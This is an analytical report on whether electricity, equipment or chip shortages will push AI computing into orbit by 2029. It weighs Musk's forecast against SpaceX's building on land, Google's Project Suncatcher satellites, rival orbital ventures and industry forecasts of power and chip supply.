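Developers can also build where electricity is plentiful. China has the most obvious surplus. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured its AI centres in 2025 and wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Even without the newest American chips, China can use that power to run its own, which add to the world's AI capacity.

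The Gulf states have attracted AI investment too, but war has made the region riskier. Josh You judged in an April 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail data centre construction, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Governments that follow Musk's advice to the G20 and build power capacity for AI companies would give developers more places to build.

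Companies that spread out their data centres could still do very large training runs by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable and training one model across them. Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can produce about 7. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though its researchers expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

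### SpaceX's own building on land

SpaceX is a good test of these arguments because it has tried most of the methods they rely on, and its chief executive predicts that those methods will soon stop working. Cape Fear Advisors reads the company's October target of 13 gigawatts or more as total capacity at the end of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues read it as new construction. Even as total capacity, the target is roughly nine times the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX has reported.

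By early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified sites for more than 9. They compare the combined 13 gigawatts to everything Google built from 1999 to 2026. One new building in Memphis took about five months, and they expect another, just across the border in Mississippi, to take four. SpaceX builds so fast that it often finds the power after construction has begun. They could trace just over 8 gigawatts of power for the 9 gigawatts of data centres, so the power supply is only slightly behind the buildings.

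Musk himself attributes SpaceX's speed to its power plants. According to *SpaceX строит собственные электростанции* (Jin, 2026), he cited Google and Anthropic, which both rent computing from SpaceX, as examples of companies held back by a lack of power. Their rentals also show that a company willing to build its own plants can still expand. SpaceX recently switched off 11 turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, to make room for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant.

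SpaceX also plans to use fuel cells on a very large scale. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* describes an application for a data centre at Starbase, the company's launch site. The planned capacity exceeds the 3.8 gigawatts of Bloom orders for off-grid AI sites that SemiAnalysis had counted in September. SpaceX intends to use the centre to train an AI model for Starmind.

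Terafab, the chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla are developing in Grimes County, Texas, will also have its own power supply. TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants* (2026) reports that Riley Trettel, who runs energy and data-centre development at SpaceX, told a public meeting, "We're bringing our own power," and promised gas plants and very large batteries. *Power 'quality' is why SpaceX's Terafab is going with on-site gas* (Freedman, 2026) quotes a tax agreement with the county in which the company said it did not expect to use the grid at all. One of the factory's two types of chip is for use in space, so SpaceX is relying on new gas power on land to make chips for its satellites.

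Musk has also said on X that SpaceX will cast its own turbine blades and vanes, the parts he blamed for the backlog. If it succeeds, SpaceX will no longer face one of the main obstacles behind his forecast.

The JPMorgan model that Benzinga cited projected 9 gigawatts on land by 2029 and a move to orbit afterwards. Under these plans, SpaceX now hopes to pass 9 gigawatts by 2027. The bank's figure may be lower because it doubted the company's targets, as many investors do. But if SpaceX comes close to those targets, 9 gigawatts will not have been the limit on land, and the case for moving to orbit in 2029 will need another basis.

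SpaceX may run short of money before it runs short of electricity. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. A year of spending at the top of SpaceX's forecast for late 2026 would come to $160 billion.

### Whether these measures will run out

Musk's reply, in effect, is that such measures work only for a while. He has not set out this argument in detail since his August post, but he has kept to its main point. In comments that EconoTimes recalled on 1 December, he said that electricity limited the expansion of AI more than chips did.

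Musk has some reason for his forecast. Developers use the easiest options first, such as sites near pipelines, states that issue permits quickly and factories with spare capacity, so each later gigawatt may be harder to find. SpaceX has already had to buy engines, turbines, batteries and fuel cells from whoever could deliver them, and it still puts up buildings faster than it can power them.

Musk's forecast would be right only if the options for powering data centres on land ran out within about three years. Engine makers are expanding their factories now, with some of the new capacity arriving as late as 2030, and SemiAnalysis expects on-site power for data centres to more than double each year for several years. Higher prices also keep bringing in new suppliers. A shortage in 2027 could easily delay many projects without stopping AI computing on land from growing in 2029.

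Musk's case is much stronger if "scaling" means keeping up the present rate of growth. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. If the world's AI capacity kept doubling from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 480 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The 240 gigawatts added in the final year would be nearly five times the yearly US market for on-site equipment that SemiAnalysis forecasts, and Ostrovsky projects only about 100 gigawatts in total for US data centres in 2030. Data centres on land probably cannot grow that fast, but Musk's first big goal for orbit, 100 gigawatts a year, would not make up the difference.

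## The case that orbital computing comes later or stays small

If power on land did run short in 2029, AI could keep growing in orbit only if companies had satellites ready. Google is also developing such satellites, and its researchers think rockets could become cheap enough to launch them around the mid-2030s. Other sceptics accept that computers on satellites are useful for certain jobs but doubt they will ever run much of the world's AI.

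### Google's Project Suncatcher

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out the engineering behind Project Suncatcher, which Google calls a "moonshot", its word for ambitious long-term research. The researchers agree with Musk about the distant future, and work backwards from one in which most AI computing happens in space. The Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as all the electricity people generate. Getting power down to the ground has been a problem for plans to build solar power stations in orbit. Google would avoid it by using the power on the satellites and sending down only the results.

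The satellites would carry Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in a sun-synchronous orbit above the line between day and night. A solar panel there collects up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. Musk's figure of five times is based on a sunnier site on the ground.

Other designers have proposed single spacecraft much larger than any rocket can carry, which robots or astronauts would have to assemble in orbit. Google would instead fly many smaller satellites and connect them by laser so that they work as one computer. Each connection would have to carry about 10,000 gigabits a second, but the laser links now on sale for satellites carry between 1 and 100.

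Equipment from data centres on land can come close to that speed by sending 24 colours of light at once, each carrying 400 gigabits a second. But it needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, and a laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometres, a typical distance between satellites today, the beam is at least 190 metres wide, and a 10-centimetre telescope catches less than 2 microwatts of a 5-watt signal. Halving the distance quadruples the light that arrives, so Google wants its satellites to fly very close together. In a laboratory test with off-the-shelf parts, the team sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap, less than a fifth of what a full link would need.

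The researchers simulated a cluster of 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 kilometres, all within one kilometre of the central satellite. Neighbours would be roughly 100 to 200 metres apart, much closer than in any constellation so far. Each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits would take the same time, so the cluster would stretch and turn on each trip round the Earth and then return to its original shape without constant engine firing. The Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly pull the pattern apart. The team calculated that, with a small adjustment to the cluster's shape, each satellite would have to correct its speed by less than 3 metres per second a year for every kilometre it strays from the central orbit. They concluded that the formation should need only a modest amount of fuel.

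### The radiation test

The team also used a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to fire protons at a current TPU, called Trillium, while it ran AI software. They estimated that a well-shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory, the part most sensitive to accumulated radiation, began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. The rest of the chip still worked at 15,000, the highest dose they tried.

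A single particle can also change a result without warning. This happened about once for every 17 rads of radiation, which in orbit would mean eight or nine errors per chip each year. For a chip that answers one request a second, the team estimated that about one answer in 3 million would be wrong, which they considered probably acceptable.

Training is more vulnerable because thousands of chips work on one calculation, and an undetected error in any of them can affect the whole model. At the rate Google measured, 10,000 chips would produce about 240 silent errors a day. Such errors also occur on the ground, and engineers can catch some of them, but the researchers left the effect on training for further study. They also left open how to cool the satellites, how to send large amounts of data to the ground, and how to deal with broken chips that no technician can reach. The simplest solution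 they offer for broken chips is to launch spares.

### Why the mid-2030s

Google based its date on launch prices. The researchers found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They started from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was about $1,800 a kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tons. To reach $200, the price has to fall by 20% almost ten times (1,800 × 0.8^9.8 ≈ 200), so the total mass launched has to double almost ten times, to about 370,000 tons. That would take about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 flights a year for ten years, which gives a date of about 2035.

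The researchers chose $200 a kilogram because at that price, launching a satellite would cost about as much per kilowatt per year as electricity does on land. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, has solar panels that produce an estimated 28 kilowatts, and lasts about five years. At $200 a kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of use. US data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. At $3,600 a kilogram, which the researchers used as the current price, the launch costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

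This comparison sets the cost of launch against the cost of electricity and leaves out the cost of the satellite. At $200 a kilogram, launch would therefore stop being prohibitive, but orbit would not necessarily be the cheapest place for AI. The threshold also depends on the price of power on land. Launch would have to fall to about $140 a kilogram to match the cheapest electricity, but only to a little over $700 to match the most expensive. If Musk is right that power on land will become scarce and expensive, orbit could compete sooner than Google's date suggests.

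The date is very uncertain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that different readings of SpaceX's history give price cuts of 18 to 24% per doubling. At 24%, the price would reach $200 after about 500 Starship flights, which would take 3 years at 180 flights a year. At 18%, it would take more than 4,000 flights, or 24 years at the same pace. The researchers say they were only checking whether a low enough price was plausible, not predicting the actual price.

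More frequent flights would also bring the date forward. Musk expects Starship to fly daily by August 2027. At that pace, SpaceX would take about five years to complete 1,800 flights, finishing in the second half of 2032. To finish by February 2029, his deadline for orbit to be the cheapest place for AI computing, it would have to average more than three flights a day from August 2027.

SpaceX could also beat Google's date because it pays only what its launches cost, while other companies pay the price it charges. The researchers estimated that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX about $460 a kilogram if it reused no parts, $60 if it used each part ten times and $15 if it used each part a hundred times. By that estimate, ten uses would take SpaceX well below $200, however little mass it had launched before. Google and Musk therefore disagree more about how soon SpaceX can reuse Starship than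 about computing in orbit.

### What the test satellite has shown

Google's first test satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. SpaceX launched it on a Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026. Google built it with Planet, which photographs the Earth from space, to test how the chips cope with the shaking of launch and then with radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

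After about three weeks of checks, engineers sent the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite a request for a haiku. Google's Gemma 4 model wrote one on board, and the satellite sent it back. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the haiku the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. Starcloud had flown an Nvidia chip of the same class almost a year earlier.

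Google's Suncatcher satellite generates at most one kilowatt, so it can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). So far Google has learned that a standard AI chip can survive a launch and work normally afterwards. It will next run longer tests of heat and radiation. If the chips do well, Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 that will generate more power and test the laser links. That is close to its original schedule, which was to fly two prototypes with Planet by early 2027, according to *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (Via Satellite, 2025).

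Stop-and-start operation also makes the software harder to write. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review that includes case studies of computers already in orbit, concludes that software there must handle power, temperature and connections that keep changing. A data centre on land holds all three nearly constant, and most AI software relies on that.

In November 2026 Google hired Blue Origin to launch a larger group of satellites on its New Glenn rocket. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) reports a target of the first quarter of 2029 and says each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as one data-centre rack. Google plans to fly its first rack-sized satellites in the quarter when Musk's deadline for orbit to be the cheapest place for AI expires. If a rack means something like Nvidia's 72-chip system, a gigawatt of computing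 would take about 4,600 of these satellites, by Musk's own estimate of the number of chips in a gigawatt. Google's announcement, *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026), still called the project a "long-term moonshot".

### Other builders and their dates

Blue Origin applied to the FCC on 19 March 2026 for permission to fly its own network of 51,600 satellites, called Project Sunrise, at altitudes of 500 to 1,800 kilometres. The satellites would communicate with the ground through TeraWave, a separate network of 5,408 communications satellites that Blue Origin also has yet to build. AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise* reports that the company expects to launch the first TeraWave satellites before the end of 2027, and that its New Glenn rocket had flown only twice when the company applied.

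Blue Origin has not said when it would launch its data-centre satellites, according to The Machine Herald (2026). It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for deploying a constellation, Particle.news reports in *Blue Origin Seeks FCC Approval for 51,600-Satellite ‘Project Sunrise’ Orbital Data Centers*. A company that expected to launch thousands of satellites by 2029 would have less need for such a waiver. Blue Origin's application presented orbital computing as "a complement" to data centres on land (Forrester, 2026, *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites*), which is a much smaller role than Musk has in mind.

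Starcloud raised $170 million in March 2026 and wants to launch 88,000 satellites. Robinson-Johnson's *Why Eric Schmidt and Jeff Bezos Are High On Space Data Centers* gave an August launch date for Starcloud's first satellite, which carried an Nvidia H100 chip. It launched three months after that date, a short delay for a new satellite company.

InternetUA, drawing on a TechCrunch article, reported in July 2026 that founders of orbital computing startups, Google's team and independent engineers agreed that orbital computing would make little difference until rockets were much cheaper and companies could mass-produce the satellites at low cost. The founders said this even though they are asking investors for money and so have reason to sound optimistic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects orbital data centres to seem a normal way to build in about a decade, according to Particle.news.

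Karen Howard, who works on science and technology at the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, also expects a wait of about ten years. She told Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, that satellites able to replace large data centres on the ground would probably come in the mid-2030s. Engineers first have to provide enough power, cooling and data transfer without making the satellites too big or heavy to launch, which she expects to require large federal investment.

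Most of these dates depend on the same guess about when rockets will become cheap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests. Except for SpaceX, the builders also have to buy launches from someone else or wait for proof that a new rocket works, so they may be right about their own prospects but too pessimistic about SpaceX's.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known critic of Musk's timetable. In February 2026 he called the idea of putting data centres in space "ridiculous". People often quote the remark without its qualification that he was speaking of "the current landscape", which Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing* included. He mentioned the difficulty of repairing a damaged part in orbit, and said that "there will come a time" for orbital data centres but that they would not matter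 "at scale this decade", according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. His view is close to Google's, since he expects large orbital data centres eventually, but not by 2029.

The two men returned to the subject in July, after Apple sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets. Musk responded to the lawsuit by repeatedly calling Altman a scammer on X. Altman replied that Musk was the one selling stock-market investors on "short-term space datacenters". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*, quotes Musk as answering, "We start flying them next year."

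Altman had disputed how soon orbital computing would reach a large scale. Musk's answer does not address that objection, because a first flight in 2027 would not settle it. Analysts cited by InternetUA expected the first launches to be demonstrations, with large-scale deployment no earlier than the 2030s. They thought a reusable Starship was still years from flying regularly and profitably, and that SpaceX would first have to meet its commitments to NASA and finish expanding Starlink.

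Both men also had money at stake. The orbital plan was a major reason for SpaceX's valuation of about $2 trillion at the time. Altman's company competes with SpaceX in AI and is spending heavily on ground-based data centres, which would lose value if orbital computing became much cheaper. Each man's confidence is weak evidence, and Altman's objection matters mainly because people with less reason to dislike Musk have also made it.

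### The jobs that suit a satellite

Some critics do not think a later date would make the idea workable. A month after Starcloud's launch, the physicist Matthew Buckley, who blogs as physicsmatt (2025), dismissed AI data centres in space as "impressive idiocy" in *The Dumbest Thing I've Seen This Week*. He accepted that a company could put one chip in orbit and train a small model on it, but objected that companies hoping to sell enormous data centres were presenting this as evidence that they could build them.

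Even the critics have few objections to small computers on satellites that have another job, and Giella points out that these already exist. Photographing the Earth is the clearest example, because a satellite can take far more pictures than it can send down. It can usually transmit only while it is over a ground station. A hypothetical satellite that sends one gigabit a second for ten minutes would deliver 75 gigabytes. If it carried an AI model that recognises ships, it could discard pictures of empty sea and use the ten minutes to send the rest, or send just a list of the ships and their locations. Planet, which sells satellite pictures of the Earth, told Via Satellite that powerful computing in orbit fitted its plans for its next satellites.

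Processing a satellite's pictures on board makes sense even when launch is expensive, because the satellite is going up anyway and the computer saves time on a crowded radio link. Chatbot users are on the ground, so answering their questions in orbit saves no transmission, and the only possible gain is cheaper or more plentiful power. Success with pictures is therefore weak evidence that satellites could take over ordinary AI work.

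The amounts of computing are also small. Giella reports a forecast of more than 60,000 satellites in orbit within four years. If each carried a kilowatt of computing, as much as Google's test satellite can power, the total would be 60 megawatts. The data centre that xAI set up in 122 days draws more than twice that.

*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a possible step between these small computers and full data centres in orbit, in which satellites run AI for users below them. This could help ships, aircraft and remote places with poor connections. But most people who use AI can get a fast connection to a data centre on land, so this service would probably remain a small part of the market.

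The argument against anything bigger is competition from data centers on the ground. Google's researchers pointed to solar panels as proof that an industry can spend 40 years cutting prices by about 20% each time total production doubles. But cheaper panels also make power cheaper on the ground, and cheaper batteries would help data centers there more than those in orbit. If the price of electricity on the ground fell as fast as the price of launch, orbital computing could get cheaper for decades and still cost more than computing on the ground.

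### The advocates' reply

Musk and other supporters of orbital computing reply that power on land is running short. Fortune (2026) reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has also warned that the industry is "running out of electricity" and has discussed computing in space as a possible long-term solution.

SpaceX could also start with an easier design than Google's. Musk expects satellites to do mostly inference, and a satellite carrying a whole rack of chips could run many models without flying 100 metres from its neighbours or exchanging terabits with them. Text questions and answers are small enough to send over an ordinary satellite link. Google's test suggests that radiation errors matter much less for inference than for training.

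Even with a simpler design, the advocates need Starship. SpaceX's Falcon fleet lifts about 2,500 tons a year. If it carried only satellites with the power and weight of a Starlink, it would add only about 120 megawatts a year. Until Starship flies regularly, companies could get very little computing into orbit at any price.

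## Will electricity, equipment or chips limit AI on land by 2029?

AI companies will need orbit in 2029 only if they have chips that they cannot run on land. Musk's main evidence that this is about to happen is a single estimate. On 29 August 2026 he wrote on X that, by a "consensus estimate", about 15 gigawatts of AI compute made in 2027 could not be switched on that year (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle*, 2026). Three days later, the summary of his G20 speech, also printed by 24/7 Wall St., gave the figure as "at least" 15 gigawatts and described the shortfall as one of power.

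In the August post, Musk called the problem "harder than just finding power" because builders also need transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, very large chillers and complicated networks. Orbit offers more sunlight but does not make equipment any easier to manufacture.

### Where the 15 gigawatts come from

The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) gave the arithmetic behind the figure in *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*. Musk cited an estimate that manufacturers will make AI chips in 2027 that need 45 to 50 gigawatts, but that builders will complete enough powered data-centre space that year for only 28 to 40 gigawatts, with a central estimate of 33. The gap between 33 and the middle of the first range is about 15 gigawatts, or nearly a third of the year's chips.

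Those ranges allow very different results. If manufacturers made 45 gigawatts of chips and builders completed space for 40, only 5 gigawatts would sit idle. At the other extreme, 50 gigawatts of chips and space for 28 would leave 22 gigawatts idle. "Consensus" also seems too strong a word. Neither Musk's post nor 华尔街见闻 names any analysts, and SemiAnalysis, which tracks data-centre construction site by site, published a much higher forecast in October.

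Almost all of the shortfall is in North America. Buyers there would receive 33 to 35 gigawatts of the chips but have new space for only 17 to 23, which leaves about 14 gigawatts idle. By the same figures, the rest of the world would have about 13.5 gigawatts of chips and space for 13. To take America's surplus, other countries would have to build more than they now plan. Even so, a company with idle chips in Texas could look for a site in Canada or Norway long before it had to consider putting them in orbit.

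The estimate also implies that chips and power were probably out of balance in 2026. That would explain how Musk's growth rates could produce a 15-gigawatt gap by 2027, when they seemed too low to do so from a balanced start. Working back from 2027 at 45% growth for chips and 15% for powered space, we find that the chips made in 2026 need about 33 gigawatts and the year's new space can take about 29. That would leave about 4 gigawatts of chips without powered space at the start of 2027.

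Some chips would be waiting even if power were plentiful, because workers have to ship, install and test them. If that takes three months, the chips that become ready to run in 2027 would be those made from October 2026 to September 2027. With output growing 45% a year, they would total about 9% less than the output of calendar 2027, a difference of roughly 4 gigawatts. A 15-gigawatt gap measured over a calendar year could therefore include only about 11 gigawatts of chips that were ready to run but lacked power.

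### The equipment between a power plant and a chip

华尔街见闻 adds that the United States has enough generating capacity but has trouble getting the electricity to data centres, or getting it there in time. The causes it lists include queues for grid connections, transformers, switchgear (the equipment that connects and isolates circuits), transmission lines, permits and gas turbines. A data centre needs all of these at once, so a delay in any one can hold up billions of dollars' worth of chips.

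Before a new customer can connect to the grid, the utility has to check whether the extra load would overload equipment elsewhere on the network and build any necessary upgrades. Colossus 2 in Memphis has high-voltage lines next to it, but Musk told the G20 that connecting to them would take a year, according to *马斯克为何警告AI电力瓶颈？* (光年亲历录, 2026), an AI-written digest of press reports.

Manufacturers of large turbines are sold out through 2030, so one ordered today would arrive after Musk's 2029 date. SpaceX hopes that casting its own turbine blades will bring its power plants online up to 18 months sooner, according to the same digest.

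虎嗅网's *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026) reports that three regional grid operators, covering Texas, the mid-Atlantic states and the Midwest, won approval early this year for $75 billion of new transmission. Much of the money is for 765-kilovolt lines, which run at the highest voltage used in the United States and can carry far more power than ordinary lines. The plans would extend the 765-kilovolt network to 10,000 miles, four times its present length. But long lines usually take most of a decade to build, so few of these will help a data centre due to open in 2028.

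A satellite would not need a grid connection, a substation or a gas turbine. It would still need wiring, liquid cooling and networking, and it would need radiators instead of chillers. No factory yet makes those radiators in nearly the numbers needed. Moving to orbit would therefore help less if more of the 15 gigawatts comes from shortages of cooling and network equipment. A shortage of electrical equipment is also easier to relieve than a shortage of land or sunlight, because manufacturers can build more factories.

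### How much builders will complete in 2027

In *Datacenters 2027*, SemiAnalysis expects builders to add about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2027, roughly as much as the world had built by the end of 2024 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026). The paper responds to the investor Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, who had called SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25.

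Their best evidence is 40 campuses due in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Most are over half finished, and crews have already installed the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment, including much of what Musk said would be missing. The firm counts several hundred other sites at an advanced stage. Gerstner would be right only if many of the 40, or nearly every other site in the world, slipped into 2028. Companies had also signed almost $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases by mid-October, which gives them a strong reason to use the space.

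JPMorgan is gloomier, based on satellite images. According to 虎嗅网, the bank reported that developers had not broken ground on more than 60% of the projects planned for completion in 2027, and that another 7% were already late, mainly because of power and local opposition. These findings are compatible with a record year, because the percentages are shares of what developers said they would build, and developers announce many projects that never get customers or electricity. If they had announced 120 gigawatts for 2027, for example, the third that was under way and on time would come to 40 gigawatts.

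How many chips would have to wait depends mostly on which construction forecast is right. The table compares the estimate Musk cited with figures that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, gave at a semiconductor conference on 23 October, which 李 reported in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*.

| 2027, in gigawatts | New AI chips | New powered space, estimate Musk cited | New data-centre capacity, SemiAnalysis |
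|---|---|---|---|
| World | 45–50 | 28–40 | about 50 |
| North America | 33–35 | 17–23 | about 35 (US only) |

By SemiAnalysis's numbers, there is enough power for every chip, even in North America. The comparison is rough because forecasters differ on whether they count power used for cooling. If cooling and other overheads took a fifth of the 50 gigawatts, 40 would remain for computing, and 5 to 10 gigawatts of chips would lack power. That gap is smaller than the one Musk predicts.

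SemiAnalysis, which sells its construction data to investors, supplies much of the evidence that building on land will go well, so a mistake in its model would affect several of the arguments against Musk. It has become less optimistic since October. In mid-November it forecast a later date for 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes that delay to the results of the US midterm elections and says that further regulatory setbacks reduced the forecast for 2028. If half the delayed capacity had been due in 2027, the forecast for that year would fall from 50 gigawatts to about 47.

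Even Gerstner's 25 gigawatts would be nearly as much AI capacity as the world had at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 30 gigawatts. Both sides of the argument about 2027 expect fast construction and disagree about how fast it will be.

### Demand in the United States, China and the world

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, expects US electricity use to set records in 2026 and 2027, after records in the previous two years, 虎嗅网 reports. Data centres account for about 5% of US demand, according to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and their use could triple by 2035. In Virginia, which has the largest cluster, they already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity.

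The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average, and 5% of that is 25 gigawatts. If data centres' use tripled, it would reach about 75 gigawatts, an increase of 50 in nine years. SemiAnalysis expects 35 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2027 alone. Capacity always exceeds average use because data centres do not run at full power all the time, but that cannot explain so large a difference. Utilities that plan for the institute's figure would be far too slow to meet the AI industry's plans. If those plans prove too ambitious, the power shortage will be much smaller than Musk expects.

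World forecasts differ just as much. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, and over 1,200 by 2030 (James 2026, *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*). Those totals are equivalent to average power use of about 65 and 137 gigawatts. Gartner therefore expects an increase of about 72 gigawatts over four years, while builders could supply that much in less than two years at the pace SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027.

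Even with such modest growth, Gartner expects data centres' electricity consumption to exceed the available capacity by 2030, according to *AI servers set to out-consume every traditional data center by 2027* (Collins, 2026). Consumption cannot literally exceed capacity, so the forecast makes sense as a warning that customers will want more electricity than suppliers now plan to provide. Some customers would then pay more, wait, generate their own power or give up, and suppliers would have a reason to change their plans.

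China's plans are the largest. 虎嗅网 cites guidance from the country's National Energy Administration that Chinese data centres will use 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 91 gigawatts, for ordinary computing as well as AI. That would be two-thirds of Gartner's forecast for the whole world. It would leave about 400 terawatt-hours for every other country, less than the world's data centres use today, so either China will fall well short of its guidance or Gartner's forecast is much too low.

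China could supply that much power without great strain. It generates about three times as much electricity as the United States (Harvey, 2026, *In 30 Months, the Cheapest Place for AI Will Be Space*), so 91 gigawatts is about 6% of its present output but would be 18% of America's. China's obstacle remains chips. If its companies can make enough of their own, AI will keep growing on land in 2029 regardless of permits or turbine supplies in the United States.

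### Why a chip shortage would remove the need for orbit

AI chips need powered space to run in, so whichever is scarcer limits how much AI computing can be added. Suppose that in 2029 manufacturers make 60 gigawatts of AI chips and builders complete powered space on land for 80. Putting 10 gigawatts of those chips into orbit would add nothing to the world's total, because they could have run on land. Orbit would have to be cheaper to be worth using. If manufacturers instead make 80 gigawatts of chips and builders complete space for 60, the same satellites would let companies run 10 gigawatts of chips that would otherwise sit idle.

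A chip shortage would make Musk's forecast wrong even if he is right about how slow it is to build on land. In February he predicted that chips would become the main obstacle in three to four years, or five by Harvey's account. That could be the same year in which he now says orbit will be the only way to scale.

New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) also describes SpaceX's plan to have more power than chips, which will let it install chips as they arrive. If other companies do the same, the industry will have more powered buildings than it has chips to fill, the reverse of what Musk predicts for 2027.

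### What limits the supply of chips

Dylan Patel told the October conference that chip supply would be harder to expand than power, 李 reports. A data-centre developer who can't get a grid connection can buy engines or fuel cells instead, but several parts of an AI chip have no such substitute, and limits on their supply could last into 2028.

He thought substrates were the tightest limit. A substrate is the layered board under a chip that connects its thousands of tiny contacts to the wider-spaced wiring of the circuit board. The main suppliers are in Japan and have been cautious about expanding, which limits the supply of ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Lasers and optical connectors, which link chips by light, are also in short supply.

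Memory has been the other main problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory. A factory that switches to HBM therefore produces much less memory, and the shortage spreads to phones and laptops.

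Memory supply is growing 20% a year, while Musk said on SpaceX's August call that demand was growing 200% or more. Prices have reflected this gap. According to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, Dylan Patel said in July that memory prices had already quadrupled, would double or triple again, and would stay high for years. By October, according to 李, memory makers were reportedly earning gross margins of 88 to 90%, which gives them a strong incentive to build more capacity.

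Chipmakers cannot add capacity quickly because their machines need cleanrooms (halls with almost no dust in the air), and few have spare space. Rasgon thought that chipmakers could raise their spending on equipment in 2026 from an expected $120 billion to about $155 billion by making better use of existing buildings, but that forecasts above $200 billion were unrealistic. New cleanrooms start to open in 2027, and most of the extra capacity arrives in 2028 and 2029.

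This timetable could support Musk's forecast. If chip and memory factories open in 2028 and 2029 while grid connections are still slow, the shortage of data center space with electricity could be at its worst when he expects it to be.

### Forecasts of chip output to 2029

SemiAnalysis sharply cut its long-term forecast of spending on AI chips on 13 November, 11 days after its previous update. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives the new figures for 2028 and 2030. 456X Semi-AI gives the other figures and the growth in silicon area, which is the total area of the processors inside the chips. Area is a better guide to physical output than spending is, because prices change.

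| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in silicon area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | – |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | 80% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | 57% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | – |

In this forecast, spending almost stops growing in 2029, but physical output keeps rising. Silicon area grows 2.8-fold between 2027 and 2029, compared with 2.1-fold at 45% a year, the middle of Musk's range. Spending per unit of area falls by about a third in each of the two years, and buyers do not usually get such price cuts during a shortage. If the forecast is right, chips will be much easier to obtain by 2029, and Musk will have been right to expect plentiful chips.

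AI would also need more memory. If its memory use rose in line with silicon area while total memory output grew 20% a year, AI's share of output would nearly double between 2027 and 2029. Memory makers could manage this if that share starts below half, but phone and laptop makers would have to accept much less memory. The November update included cheaper HBM, so SemiAnalysis no longer seems to expect memory to stay as scarce as it was in the summer.

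Electricity demand does not necessarily rise as fast as the number of chips. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI chips' power needs by about a third, 456X Semi-AI reports. Lower estimates of how much power future chips will draw account for 60% of the reduction for 2030. For Nvidia's chips alone, the forecast of total power fell by 14% for 2027, 35% for 2028 and 50% for 2029, according to EconoTimes. If each new chip needs less electricity than planners assumed, the same power plant can run more of them, which Musk's comparison of chip growth with electricity growth leaves out.

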